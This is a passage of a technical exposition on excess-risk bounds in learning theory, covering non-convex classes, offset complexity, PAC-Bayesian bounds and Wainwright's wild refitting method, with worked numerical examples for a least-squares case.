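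For unbounded functions, Liang and colleagues give a high-probability bound, but they assume that $\|h\|_n^2$ is not much smaller than $\|h\|^2$ for all $h$ at once. For a convex class, $\|h\|_n^2$ must be at least three quarters of $\|h\|^2$, whereas the small-ball condition guarantees only that it is at least some fixed fraction of $\|h\|^2$.

### Learning from a class that is not convex

Two years earlier, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical Entropy, Minimax Regret and Minimax Risk*, proved exact oracle inequalities for bounded classes that need not be convex. They split the sample into three parts, using the first to cover the class with balls of radius $\varepsilon$, the second to compute the ERM within each ball, and the third to choose the weights for combining these minimisers. Combining the centres of the balls would not be enough if $f^*$ is outside $F$, because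 the risk of a centre within $\varepsilon$ of $f_F$ can exceed $R(f_F)$ by order $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^2$.

The excess risk has the same rate as for convex classes. But for $p\le2$ the right radius is $n^{-1/(2+p)}$, so the user must know $p$. At $n=10{,}000$ the radius is 0.025 for $p=\frac12$ and 0.046 for $p=1$.

Liang and colleagues removed the need for this input by using the star estimator, which Jean-Yves Audibert had proposed for finite classes. The estimator first finds the ERM $\hat g$ in $F$, then minimises the training error again over all line segments that join $\hat g$ to members of $F$. The resulting $\hat f$ satisfies the inequality of the convex case for any class, with $\frac1{18}\|\hat f-f\|_n^2$ on the right-hand side.

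For the class of two constants, the star estimator returns the sample mean, which has a lower risk than either constant, so its excess risk over $f_F$ is negative. For a non-convex subset of the 50-dimensional space in the bounded example, the factor $\frac1{18}$ raises the bound from 0.33 to 3.7.

### A condition on the estimator

A bound on the expected excess risk can hide large errors when the excess risk can be negative, because very negative values offset very positive ones. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2024), in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, mention two methods for linear regression that have the best possible expected rate and yet, for some distributions, have an excess risk above a fixed constant with a fixed probability. Their own theorem holds with high probability. It replaces the variance condition with the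 offset condition, which requires that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_n(\hat f)-R_n(f_F)\le-\gamma\,\|\hat f-f_F\|_n^2+\varepsilon(\delta).$$

The estimator must fit the sample better than $f_F$ does by a margin that grows with its distance from $f_F$, up to an allowance $\varepsilon(\delta)$. Under squared loss, ERM over a convex class satisfies this with $\gamma=1$ and no allowance, and the star estimator does so with $\gamma=\frac1{18}$.

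Unlike the variance condition, which restricts the distribution, the offset condition restricts the estimator and the sample. If $\|f-f_F\|^2\le B\,\mathcal E(f)$ holds for every distribution, it holds for the distribution that puts equal weight on the $n$ observations. The best predictor for that distribution is the ERM, so the ERM satisfies the offset condition with $\gamma=1/B$.

Suppose that responses and predictions lie in $[-b,b]$ and that the loss has slope at most $L$ in the prediction. Let $L'=L+\gamma b$, and let the range $\hat F$ contain every predictor that the estimator can return. With probability at least $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$,

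$$\mathcal E(\hat f)\le c_1L'\,\mathrm{Off}\Big(\frac{\gamma}{L'}\Big)+c_2\frac{L'^2\log(1/\delta_1)}{\gamma n}+\varepsilon(\delta_2),$$

$$\mathrm{Off}(\gamma)=\mathbb E\sup_{h}\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ih(x_i)-\gamma\|h\|_n^2-\gamma\|h\|^2\Big\},$$

where $h$ ranges over the star hull of the differences between $\hat F$ and $f_F$. The complexity term is never larger than the corresponding one from a critical radius. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are universal but unspecified.

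Talagrand's inequality needs a bound on the variance, which the subtracted squares provide here. Let $h$ attain the supremum, with noise term $A$ and total subtracted squares $S$. For $0\le\lambda\le1$, the function $\lambda h$ is also in the star hull and has score $\lambda A-\lambda^2S$. Since $\lambda=1$ gives the highest score, $A\ge2S$, so the supremum $A-S$ is at least $S$. If the supremum is small, the maximiser is therefore small too, and no single observation has much influence. The variance of the supremum is then at most a constant times its mean, up to the factor $1/n$.

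The theorem covers choosing from $M$ fixed predictors, where the star estimator reaches the rate $(\log M)/n$ with high probability. ERM over all weighted averages of the $M$ predictors also satisfies the offset condition, but it has a much larger range, and its excess risk can be of order $1/\sqrt n$, as Lecué and Mendelson proved in 2009. The bound therefore depends on the complexity of the range $\hat F$, which may exceed that of $F$.

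Early stopping is another application. Gradient descent starts from the zero coefficient vector and reduces the training error of a linear function step by step, and the user stops it before it reaches the minimum. The reference is the best coefficient vector $\theta$ of length at most 1, but the iterates $\theta_t$ can leave the unit ball, so the variance condition may fail. For squared loss and very small steps,

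$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac12\|\theta_t-\theta\|^2=-\Big[R_n(f_t)-R_n(f_\theta)+\|f_t-f_\theta\|_n^2\Big],$$

where $f_t$ and $f_\theta$ are the corresponding linear functions and $t$ is the sum of the step sizes so far. The offset condition with $\gamma=1$ says that the bracket is at most $\varepsilon$. As long as it is larger, $\frac12\|\theta_t-\theta\|^2$ falls at a rate above $\varepsilon$. This quantity starts at no more than $\frac12$ and cannot become negative, so the condition must hold at some time up to $1/(2\varepsilon)$. The argument doesn't tell the user when, because $\theta$ is unknown, but held-out data can help to choose the stopping time.

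Kanade and colleagues keep the assumption that responses and predictions are bounded, but allow any input distribution. Linear functions truncated at $\pm1$ form a nonconvex class, but the star estimator can still use it, even for input distributions that make the worst-case risk of ordinary least squares infinite. Neither this setting nor Mendelson's contains the other. For example, the indicator of a rare event is bounded, but a class containing indicators of arbitrarily rare events satisfies no small-ball condition.

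### Offset complexity in classification

For 0–1 losses, Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, used offset complexity to refine the logarithm in the bound of Massart and Nédélec. Earlier work had shown that $\log(nh^2/V)$, where $h$ is the margin, can be replaced by the logarithm of the star number if that is smaller. The star number is the largest number of points for which $F$ contains a classifier and, for each point, another classifier that disagrees with the first at that point but agrees with it at the others. It is 2 for the rules "$x\le a$" and unlimited for intervals. For the rules "$x\le a$" with $n=10{,}000$ and $h=0.5$, this replacement reduces the logarithmic factor from 7.8 to about 1.

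Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke show that $V$ and the star number together do not determine the error of ERM. Their bound instead uses the entropy of small neighbourhoods within the class, and under regularity conditions they prove a lower bound in terms of the same quantity. The user still has to know the class and the margin, and $f^*$ must belong to $F$.

### A Gaussian process and a distance oracle

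Heavy tails can make a Rademacher average much larger than its large-sample limit. By the central limit theorem, $\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_i\sigma_ih(x_i)$ approaches a Gaussian variable $G_h$ with variance $\|h\|^2$. The expected supremum of $G_h$ over a class depends only on the distances $\|f-g\|$, so it is the same for light and heavy tails. Bartl and Mendelson (2026), in *Do We Really Need the Rademacher Complexities?*, prove that for squared loss and a convex class, this expected supremum is enough to bound the excess risk at finite $n$.

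Let $\sigma^2$ be the risk of $f_F$. Their main radius $r$ is the smallest that satisfies both

$$\mathbb E\sup_{\|h\|\le r}G_h\le\kappa\sqrt n\,r\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E\sup_{\|h\|\le r}G_h\le\kappa\sqrt n\,\frac{r^2}{\sigma},$$

where $h$ ranges over differences between members of $F$ and $\kappa$ is a constant. For linear functions of $d$ features the supremum is about $r\sqrt d$. Once $n$ is large enough for the left-hand inequality, the other gives $r^2=\sigma^2d/(\kappa^2n)$, the critical radius up to a constant. The excess risk is of order $r^2$ with high probability. The theorem also assumes a limit on fourth moments and a mild bound on the entropy of the class.

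The new input is a distance oracle, a function $D(f,g)$ that the user can evaluate and that satisfies

$$\frac1\eta\,\|f-g\|\le D(f,g)\le\eta\,\|f-g\|$$

for some known $\eta\ge1$. For linear functions it is enough to know the covariance matrix of the features up to a factor of $\eta^2$. The oracle carries no information about the responses.

The procedure first uses the oracle to build a sequence of increasingly fine nets of predictors. It then uses half of the sample to estimate each predictor's risk roughly and discards those with a high risk. This step also estimates the noise variance to within a factor of two, unless the variance is very small. An earlier procedure by Lugosi and Mendelson needed an upper bound on the variance in advance. The procedure uses the other half of the sample to estimate the difference in risk between any two remaining predictors. Each estimate is a sum of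 small differences along the nets, as in the entropy integral, but with robust estimates of the means instead of plain averages. One robust estimate is the median of the averages of several blocks of data, since a few huge values can distort only a few blocks. The procedure returns a predictor that no other beats by more than a small allowance.

The nets must be fine in the true distance, which depends on the distribution of the inputs. In the bounded theory, sample distances could replace the true ones. With heavy tails, a single large value can distort the sample distances, as in Mendelson's example, and the small-ball condition protects only against sample distances that are too small. Bartl and Mendelson leave open whether the oracle is needed.

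They compare the two theories for linear functions of $d$ features whose absolute coefficients sum to at most 1. To reach a fixed accuracy, the Gaussian bound needs a sample of order $\log d$, while for some distributions the Rademacher bounds need at least order $d^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, these are 14 and 32 for a million features, so the gain in this example is large only in very high dimension. The procedure is also computationally infeasible, and under heavy tails ERM can fall far short of the procedure's guarantee.

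### Complexity relative to a prior

PAC-Bayesian bounds instead measure complexity by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions over the predictors in $F$. The user chooses the prior $\pi$ before seeing the data, and the method returns the posterior $Q$ after training. The bound concerns the average excess risk of predictors drawn from $Q$, and its complexity term is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)=\mathbb E_Q\log(dQ/d\pi)$. If $\pi$ is uniform on $M$ predictors and $Q$ puts all its mass on one of them, the divergence is $\log M$, the size term of the finite-class bounds.

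The proof uses the annealed excess risk, defined for a number $\eta>0$ as

$$A_\eta(f)=-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb E\,e^{-\eta g_f},$$

where $g_f$ is the excess loss over $f_F$. For independent observations, the variable $\exp\big(\eta n[A_\eta(f)-P_ng_f]\big)$ has mean exactly 1 for every $f$, so its average over the prior also has mean 1. By Markov's inequality, that average is at most $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For any function $Z$ of the predictor, $\mathbb E_QZ\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\log\mathbb E_\pi e^Z$. Therefore, for all posteriors at once,

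$$\mathbb E_Q A_\eta(f)\le\mathbb E_Q\big[R_n(f)-R_n(f_F)\big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta n}.$$

This step requires neither a bounded loss nor a variance condition. But $A_\eta(f)$ is smaller than the excess risk, by about $\frac\eta2\mathrm{Var}(g_f)$ for small $\eta$. If the variance condition holds, setting $\eta=1/B$ limits this gap to about half of the excess risk. Without a value for $B$, the user cannot convert the bound on $A_\eta(f)$ into a bound on the excess risk. For the constants 0 and 1, $B$ is about 100, so $\eta$ has to be about 0.01, which multiplies the complexity term by 100.

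In the running example, $A_\eta(f)=(1-2\eta\sigma^2)\|f-f^*\|_n^2$ exactly, and $\eta=\frac14$ is the best choice. Suppose the 50 coefficients of the standardised features are independent normal variables with mean zero under the prior, and normal around the least-squares coefficients with variance $1/n$ under the posterior. The empirical term is then zero on average, and the bound is $8(\mathrm{KL}+3)/n$ with 95% confidence. The table gives the bound for two priors and two lengths of the fitted coefficient vector.

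| Prior standard deviation | Length 1 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 4.1 |

A predictor drawn from this posterior has an average excess risk of 0.01. The narrow prior gives a slightly better bound if the coefficients are small, but a useless one otherwise. Unlike the unit ball, the prior excludes no linear function, but choosing it still requires a guess about the size of the coefficients. The user must fix the prior before seeing the data, or choose it using one part of the sample and apply the bound to the rest.

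Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, strengthen earlier bounds of this type by Tong Zhang. Their complexity is smaller than the one based on the divergence, which in the table comes mostly from a term of size $\frac d2\log n$. It contains a weight function that the user can choose freely, and one choice corresponds to a prior. A constant weight gives a complexity measure for ERM that does not depend on the data, which they bound by Rademacher complexity and then by entropy. By separately assuming the variance condition, they recover the optimal rates for VC classes and for classes with an entropy exponent. They assume bounded losses.

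### Offset complexity as a training problem

Each of these theorems leaves the user with a supremum over a known set of functions or a divergence from a chosen prior. For a neural network, the divergence requires access to the weights and a prior over them, and the suprema again have no formula. Offset complexity with the products $\sigma_i\xi_i$ has a useful property here. Completing the square gives

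$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\xi_ih(x_i)-\|h\|_n^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_F(x_i)+\sigma_i\xi_i-f(x_i)\big)^2.$$

Ordinary least-squares training on the responses $f_F(x_i)+\sigma_i\xi_i$ therefore finds the supremum without searching a ball or tuning a multiplier, provided it reaches the true minimum over $F$. But $f_F$ and the $\xi_i$ are unknown. Wild refitting replaces them with fitted values and residuals, and needs only black-box access to the training procedure.

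## Wild refitting for squared loss, 2025

Wainwright introduced wild refitting in June 2025. The name comes from the wild bootstrap, a resampling method from the 1980s that also multiplies residuals by random signs. Wild bootstrap theory is asymptotic and describes distributions over many draws of the signs, whereas Wainwright's bounds hold at a finite sample size and for a single draw.

### The procedure

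The user has a training procedure $\mathcal M$, which turns any vector of $n$ responses into a predictor, and has already computed $\hat f=\mathcal M(y)$. The inputs stay fixed throughout. The user chooses a pilot predictor $\tilde f$, often $\hat f$ itself, and a noise scale $\rho>0$. Wild refitting then takes three steps.

1. Compute the residuals $\tilde w_i=y_i-\tilde f(x_i)$.
2. Draw independent random signs $\varepsilon_i$ and form the wild responses $y_i^\diamond=\hat f(x_i)+\rho\,\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i$.
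3. Retrain on them to obtain the wild predictor $f_\rho^\diamond=\mathcal M(y^\diamond)$.

In the new data set the true function is $\hat f$ and the noise is $\rho\,\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i$. The user knows both, so it is possible to measure how far the retrained predictor follows the noise. The measure is the wild optimism,

$$\mathrm{Opt}^\diamond(\rho)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i\big(f_\rho^\diamond(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\big),$$

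which has the same form as the true optimism. The signs leave the size of each residual unchanged, so a region with noisy responses also gets large artificial noise. This is why the method tolerates uneven noise. A method that shuffled the residuals among the inputs would lose that information.

### Retraining finds the supremum

The wild complexity is a local complexity around the fitted predictor, with sign-flipped residuals in place of the noise:

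$$W_n(r)=\sup_{f\in F:\ \|f-\hat f\|_n\le r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i\big(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\big).$$

Wainwright's key lemma is that the wild optimism equals this supremum at the radius that the refit happens to reach:

$$\mathrm{Opt}^\diamond(\rho)=W_n(r_\rho),\qquad r_\rho=\|f_\rho^\diamond-\hat f\|_n.$$

To see why, expand the squares in the training error on the wild responses. Up to a constant, the training error of $f$ is

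$$\|f-\hat f\|_n^2-\frac{2\rho}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i\big(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\big).$$

If some $f$ in $F$ were no further from $\hat f$ than the refit is, but had a larger correlation with the signed residuals, its training error would be lower than the refit's. This is impossible because the refit minimises the training error, so the refit attains the supremum of the correlation over its own ball.

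Earlier computations of local complexity maximised over an explicit class, either restricted to a ball or with a multiplier to tune. Wild refitting does the maximisation with the existing training code. The user can trace the whole curve $W_n(r)$ by retraining at several noise scales, since a larger $\rho$ never gives a smaller distance $r_\rho$.

The proof does not use convexity or any description of $F$, but it requires training to reach the exact minimum over the same class every time, which is a real restriction for neural networks. If the user starts retraining from the weights of $\hat f$ and runs only a few steps, the refit stays close to $\hat f$ and its correlation with the signed residuals can be far below the supremum.

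The lemma also assumes that the method limits $F$ by a hard constraint, such as a maximum norm. Many methods instead add a penalty to the training error, and a refit then attains the supremum only among functions whose penalty is no larger than its own. In ridge regression, retraining on the fitted values also shrinks them a second time, even with $\rho=0$, so $r_\rho$ includes a distance unrelated to noise. Wainwright leaves the theory for added penalties to future work.

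### From wild optimism to true optimism

Let $f_F$ be the best predictor in $F$ at the training inputs, let $a=\|f_F-f^*\|_n$ be the square root of the approximation error, and let $w_{\max}$ be the largest $|w_i|$ in the sample. Theorem 1 takes any radius $r\ge\|\hat f-f_F\|_n$ and the noise scale $\rho$ at which the refit lands at distance $2r$ from $\hat f$. If the noise values are independent and symmetrically distributed, then for any $t>0$, with probability at least $1-4e^{-t^2}$,

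$$\mathrm{Opt}(\hat f)\le\mathrm{Opt}^\diamond(\rho)+\underbrace{(3r+a)\,\frac{2w_{\max}t}{\sqrt n}}_{\text{deviation}}+\underbrace{\sup_{\|f-\hat f\|_n\le2r}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\big(\tilde f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\big)}_{\text{pilot error }A_n(\tilde f)}.$$

The proof gets from the unseen noise to the computable quantity in five moves.

- It splits $\hat f-f^*$ into $\hat f-f_F$ and $f_F-f^*$. The second part is fixed, so its product with symmetric noise is a sum of fixed numbers with random signs, and this gives the term with $a$.
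- It bounds the product of the noise with $\hat f-f_F$ by a supremum over the ball of radius $r$ around $f_F$. A symmetric noise value has a random sign that is independent of its size, so the supremum is a function of random signs and stays close to its mean.
- It moves the centre of the ball from the unknown $f_F$ to the known $\hat f$. Any function within $r$ of $f_F$ is within $2r$ of $\hat f$, which is where the distance $2r$ comes from.
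- It replaces the average over fresh signs with the single draw that the user made, at the price of another deviation term.
- It replaces each noise value with the residual, using $w_i=\tilde w_i+(\tilde f(x_i)-f^*(x_i))$. The part that the residual misses becomes the pilot error.

The deviation term depends on the noise only through its largest value, so the noise can have much heavier tails than a Gaussian. If its $k$th absolute moment is at most $C$ for some $k>2$, the expected largest value is at most $(Cn)^{1/k}$, and the ratio of the deviation term to $r$ still tends to zero.

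The pilot error is the wild complexity with $\tilde f-f^*$ in place of the residuals. Wainwright expects it to be smaller than the wild optimism if the pilot is reasonably accurate, because the pilot's errors are then smaller than the noise. This is not a theorem, and the user cannot check it because the pilot error depends on the unknown $f^*$.

### Bounding the distance to the best predictor

Theorem 1 needs a radius $r$ at least as large as the unknown estimation error $\hat r=\|\hat f-f_F\|_n$. Theorem 2 provides one. It requires the training procedure to be firmly non-expansive around $f^*$, which means that for any perturbation $u$ of the responses,

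$$\|\mathcal M(f^*+u)-f_F\|_n^2\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nu_i\big(\mathcal M(f^*+u)(x_i)-f_F(x_i)\big).$$

Least squares over a convex class always has this property. Putting $u=w$ gives the basic inequality without its factor 2, with $f_F$ in place of $f^*$. For any $t\ge3$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t^2}$,

$$\hat r^2\le\max\Big\{W_n\big((2+\tfrac1t)\hat r\big),\ \frac{t^4}{n}\Big\}+\frac{6w_{\max}}{t}\,\hat r^2+A_n(\tilde f),$$

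where the pilot error now has radius $(2+\frac1t)\hat r$. The term $t^4/n$ covers the case where $\hat r$ is already below $t^2/\sqrt n$. The extra $\frac1t$ in the radius comes from proving the bound for all radii at once, on a grid whose steps have ratio $1+\frac1t$.

The unknown $\hat r$ appears on both sides. For a convex class $W_n(u)/u$ never increases with $u$, and with this fact Theorem 2 takes a form that uses a single refit at any noise scale $\rho$:

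$$\hat r^2\le\max\Big\{r_\rho^2,\ \frac{\hat r}{r_\rho}W_n\big((2+\tfrac1t)r_\rho\big),\ \frac{t^4}{n}\Big\}+\frac{6w_{\max}}{t}\,\hat r^2+A_n(\tilde f).$$

Without the remainder terms this says roughly that

$$\hat r\le B(\rho)=\max\Big\{r_\rho,\ \frac{2W_n(r_\rho)}{r_\rho}\Big\}.$$

The user can compute both quantities in the maximum from the refit. As $\rho$ grows, $r_\rho$ rises and $2W_n(r_\rho)/r_\rho$ falls or stays level. The user raises $\rho$ until the two are equal, and their common value is the best bound on $\hat r$.

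This bound is the radius $r$ in Theorem 1. The user finds the scale at which the refit is at distance $2r$, computes the wild optimism at that scale, and substitutes it, together with the remainder terms, for the true optimism in the optimism identity.

One draw of signs is enough, but searching over noise scales takes several full training runs. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, consider even one full-scale refit too computationally demanding for the largest models, so they retrain on small subsamples.

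### The running example in closed form

In the running example, least squares with $d=50$ features, $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, one can compute every quantity by hand. Take $\hat f$ as its own pilot. The residual vector is $\tilde w=(I-\Pi)w$, where $\Pi$ is the projection onto the feature space. Retraining projects the wild responses, and the fitted values are already in the space, so

$$f_\rho^\diamond-\hat f=\rho\,\Pi(\varepsilon\tilde w),\qquad \mathrm{Opt}^\diamond(\rho)=\rho s^2,\qquad s^2=\frac{\|\Pi(\varepsilon\tilde w)\|^2}{n},$$

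where $\varepsilon\tilde w$ is the vector of sign-flipped residuals. Averaging over the signs removes all cross terms. In the balanced design every response has weight $d/n$ in its own fitted value, so the mean of $s^2$ given the data is $d/n$ times the training error. Averaging over the noise as well gives

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Opt}^\diamond(1)=\sigma^2\,\frac dn\Big(1-\frac dn\Big)=0.005\times0.995=0.004975.$$

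The true optimism has mean 0.005, and the user obtained almost this number without supplying $d$, $\sigma$ or the fact that the class is linear.

At $\rho=1$, though, the wild optimism is only an estimate of the true optimism, not an upper bound. Both vary by about 20% from sample to sample, and with Gaussian noise they vary independently, because the wild optimism depends only on the residuals and the signs. The wild optimism therefore falls below the true optimism in about half of all samples, and $\rho$ would have to be about 1.6 for it to be larger in 95% of them. The independence also means that wild refitting, like cross-validation, cannot distinguish a fit with unusually large error from one with unusually small error. Wainwright's guarantee does concern the particular predictor at hand, but in this example the bound does not vary with that predictor's error.

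The theorems ask for more than $\rho=1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the wild complexity is $W_n(r)=rs$ with $s\approx0.0705$. The two parts of $B(\rho)$ are $\rho s$ and $2s$, so every $\rho$ up to 2 gives the best value:

$$\hat r\le2s=0.141,\qquad\hat r^2\le4s^2\approx0.020.$$

The excess risk is $\hat r^2$ because $f^*$ lies in $F$, so the bound is about four times the true value before remainder terms. The factor of 4 comes entirely from doubling the radius of the ball when its centre moves from $f_F$ to $\hat f$. In a linear class the centre makes no difference, and solving $W_n(r)=r^2$ would have given 0.005.

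Using the radius 0.141 in Theorem 1 gives a worse bound here. The noise scale has to be 4 and the wild optimism is 0.02, which is doubled to give an excess-risk bound of 0.04. When $f^*$ belongs to $F$, Theorem 2 already bounds the excess risk, so Theorem 1 is not needed.

Setting $\rho=1$ also gives the offset complexity of the previous section, with the residuals as the noise and $\hat f$ as the centre. It equals $2\,\mathrm{Opt}^\diamond(1)-r_1^2=s^2$, or about 0.005, and computing it requires no radius. Neither of Wainwright's theorems covers this use of the refit.

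### The remainder terms at this sample size

The largest of 10,000 standard normal noise values is typically about 4 in size. Suppose first that the user somehow knows the error radius exactly, so that $r=0.071$ in Theorem 1. For 95% confidence $t$ is about 2.1. The three terms are then

$$\underbrace{0.010}_{\text{wild optimism}}+\underbrace{3\times0.071\times\frac{2\times4\times2.1}{100}}_{\text{deviation: }0.036}+\underbrace{0.0007}_{\text{pilot error}}\approx0.046.$$

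The excess-risk bound is twice this, 0.09, which is 18 times the true value. Most of the bound is the deviation term. The pilot error is negligible because $\hat f$ is an excellent pilot here.

However, the radius has to come from Theorem 2, where the remainders are far larger. The term $\frac{6w_{\max}}t\hat r^2$ has to be smaller than the $\hat r^2$ on the left-hand side, which requires $t>24$, but then $t^4/n$ is above 33. The best choice, $t=30$, gives a bound of 405 on $\hat r^2$.

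One can do better by changing the units of the response. The printed bound is not the same in all units, because $t^4/n$ stays fixed when the responses are rescaled while the other terms change. Dividing all responses by 12, applying the theorem with $t=3$ and converting back gives

$$\hat r^2\le\frac{12^2\times3^4/n}{1-\frac{24}{36}}=3.5.$$

This is still 700 times the true excess risk and above the noise variance of 1, so the theorems give no useful guarantee in the running example at $n=10{,}000$. The ratio stays roughly the same with more data, because for fixed $d$ the bound and the true excess risk both fall roughly like $1/n$. The rescaled bound drops below the noise variance at about 40,000 observations.

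Wainwright regards $t^4/n$ as a lower-order term except in the simplest parametric problems. This is reasonable for rich classes, since the term does not grow with the complexity of the class, but a problem with fifty features and 10,000 observations is one of the simple ones. The condition $t>6w_{\max}$, however, does not depend on the class. Hu and Simchi-Levi's version of the radius bound assumes noise of size at most $\tau$ and has a similar condition, $t>4\tau$. With $\tau=4$ and 10,000 observations, the term $t^2/\sqrt n$ in their bound on $\hat r$ is above 2.5, so the bound on the squared error is above 6.

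### Models that fit the data perfectly

The factor $1-d/n$ in the wild optimism hardly matters at $d=50$, but it matters a great deal when the number of parameters approaches the number of observations, because the residuals then shrink towards zero while the noise does not. The table shows typical values for balanced designs with $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, again with $\hat f$ as its own pilot. The last two columns divide the wild complexity and the pilot error by the radius of the ball to make them comparable.

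| $d$ | True excess risk | Wild optimism at $\rho=1$ | Optimised bound $4s^2$ | Wild complexity / radius | Pilot error / radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 9,900 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

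The wild optimism rises until $d$ reaches half of $n$ and then falls, while the true excess risk keeps rising. The optimised bound is below the true excess risk once $d$ exceeds 7,500. At $d=n$ the model fits every response exactly, so all residuals are zero and the wild responses equal the fitted values. Retraining then returns $\hat f$ at every noise scale, and the wild optimism is exactly zero.

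Theorem 1 still holds because the pilot error grows as the wild optimism shrinks. The pilot error is the larger term from $d=5{,}000$ upwards, and at $d=n$ it is the whole bound. But the user can compute only the wild optimism. Many large neural networks interpolate their training data, so this case is common in the settings that motivate black-box methods.

A different pilot fixes this. Suppose $f^*$ depends on the 50 features and the user wants to evaluate an interpolating model with 10,000. If the pilot is the least-squares fit on the 50 features, its residuals are nearly the true noise, and the wild optimism at $\rho=1$ is about 0.995, close to the true value of 1. Wainwright allows any pilot for this reason and notes that choices other than $\hat f$ can perform better. But this pilot has an excess risk of 0.005, compared with 1 for the model under evaluation, so a user who has it would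 do better to use it for prediction.

Hu and Simchi-Levi tried to prove what had only been expected about the pilot error. For two very rich classes of continuous functions on an interval, defined by how fast their Fourier coefficients decay, they state that the pilot error is at most the sum of two wild complexities plus a term of order $r/\sqrt n$. The inequality cannot hold when $\hat f$ interpolates and is its own pilot. The wild complexities are then zero, and $\tilde f-f^*$ is the entire noise. A class that can fit any responses contains functions that follow this noise with its signs flipped, so the pilot error is of order $r$. Classes this rich can interpolate, so the pilot in their theorem cannot be the interpolating fit.

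### What the user still has to supply

Wild refitting needs no dimension, entropy exponent, prior or variance condition. Several other inputs remain.

The noise must be independent across observations and symmetric. Without symmetry, Wainwright's bound loses a factor of two, because the proof compares the noise with an independent copy of itself. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2025) extend the method to other losses in *Perturbing the Derivative*, and argue that asymmetric noise calls for a second refit with all signs reversed, since a refit in one direction gives too little information about the other. In a linear class, the reversed refit gives the same wild optimism as the original.

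The largest noise value $w_{\max}$ appears in both theorems. The largest residual is a natural estimate of it when the fit is good, but can be far too small when the model nearly interpolates the data. Heavy-tailed noise also produces very large values in some samples and none in others, so a single sample gives a poor estimate of the tail.

The approximation error appears as $a$ in Theorem 1, and it is part of the pilot error whenever the pilot comes from $F$. It also affects the bracket $R_n(\hat f)-R_n(f^*)$ in the optimism identity. If $f^*$ lies in $F$, the bracket is zero or negative and the user can drop it. Otherwise it can be positive, and computing it requires $R_n(f^*)$, the average of the squared noise in this sample. Knowing $\sigma=1$ exactly would not be enough at $n=10{,}000$, because that average fluctuates by more than the excess risk.

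A user who only wants the excess risk over the best predictor in $F$ does not need the noise level. For a linear class, this excess risk is exactly $\hat r^2$, which Theorem 2 bounds. For other convex classes it is at most $\hat r^2+2a\hat r$, so the bound again depends on the approximation error.

Theorem 2 also needs convexity or non-expansiveness. The non-expansive inequality fails, for example, for the class of two constants, 0 and 1, when $Y$ has mean 0.495 and ERM picks the wrong constant. In those samples $\hat r^2=1$, while the right-hand side is the average noise, barely more than 0.005. Wainwright notes that non-expansiveness can hold locally for some non-convex sets. For a neural network, non-expansiveness would be an assumption that nobody can check with black-box access alone.

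The theorems concern the error at the training inputs. When $d$ is close to $n$, the error at fresh inputs can be much larger. Hu and Simchi-Levi's 2026 paper extends the method to random design, but it needs new assumptions about the class and the inputs.

### Choosing a tuning parameter

Wainwright's experiments use wild refitting mainly to choose between predictors trained on the same data. This is easier than certifying one of them, because the unknown $R_n(f^*)$ is the same for all candidates and cancels. The candidates can therefore be compared by their training error plus twice their wild optimism.

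In the earlier example with 10, 50 and 500 groups, the expected values of this criterion at $\rho=1$ are 1.003, 1.005 and 1.045. They are close to the values of Mallows's $C_p$ and rank the models in the same order, although the user supplied neither the dimensions nor the noise variance. The criterion fails in the same case as the bound. If the user adds a model that splits the 10,000 observations into 5,000 pairs, its training error is 0.5, its wild optimism is 0.25 and its criterion is 1.000, so the rule would choose this model, with an excess risk of 0.5, over one with an excess risk of 0.003.

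### Wainwright's experiments

The simplest experiment estimates a function on the unit interval from noisy values at equally spaced points. Wainwright starts with a function made of three flat steps and smooths it by increasing amounts. The experiment compares Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the squared differences between neighbouring fitted values and suits smooth functions, with total variation, which penalises the absolute differences and suits steps. As the function became smoother, the true error of Tikhonov regularisation fell and that of total variation rose. The wild estimates, at noise scales 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, showed the same trends. Wainwright then used the estimates at scale 1.2 to pick a method for each degree of smoothing and compared the result with that of an oracle that chooses using the true errors.

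The motion-capture experiment recovers the three-dimensional movement of a person picking something up from two-dimensional camera frames. The data are 41 markers in 238 frames, which give 19,516 observed numbers and 29,274 unknown ones. To make the problem solvable, the estimator limits the nuclear norm of the matrix of positions, which is the sum of its singular values. This limit favours movements that combine a few basic shapes. Wainwright added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 and tried nine limits between 200 and 900. The reconstructed figure spun erratically at 900 and shrank at 200. The wild estimate of the error at scale 1.2 was smallest at a limit of about 330, where the reconstructed figure was close to the true one. The theorems cover this estimator because it uses a hard convex constraint.

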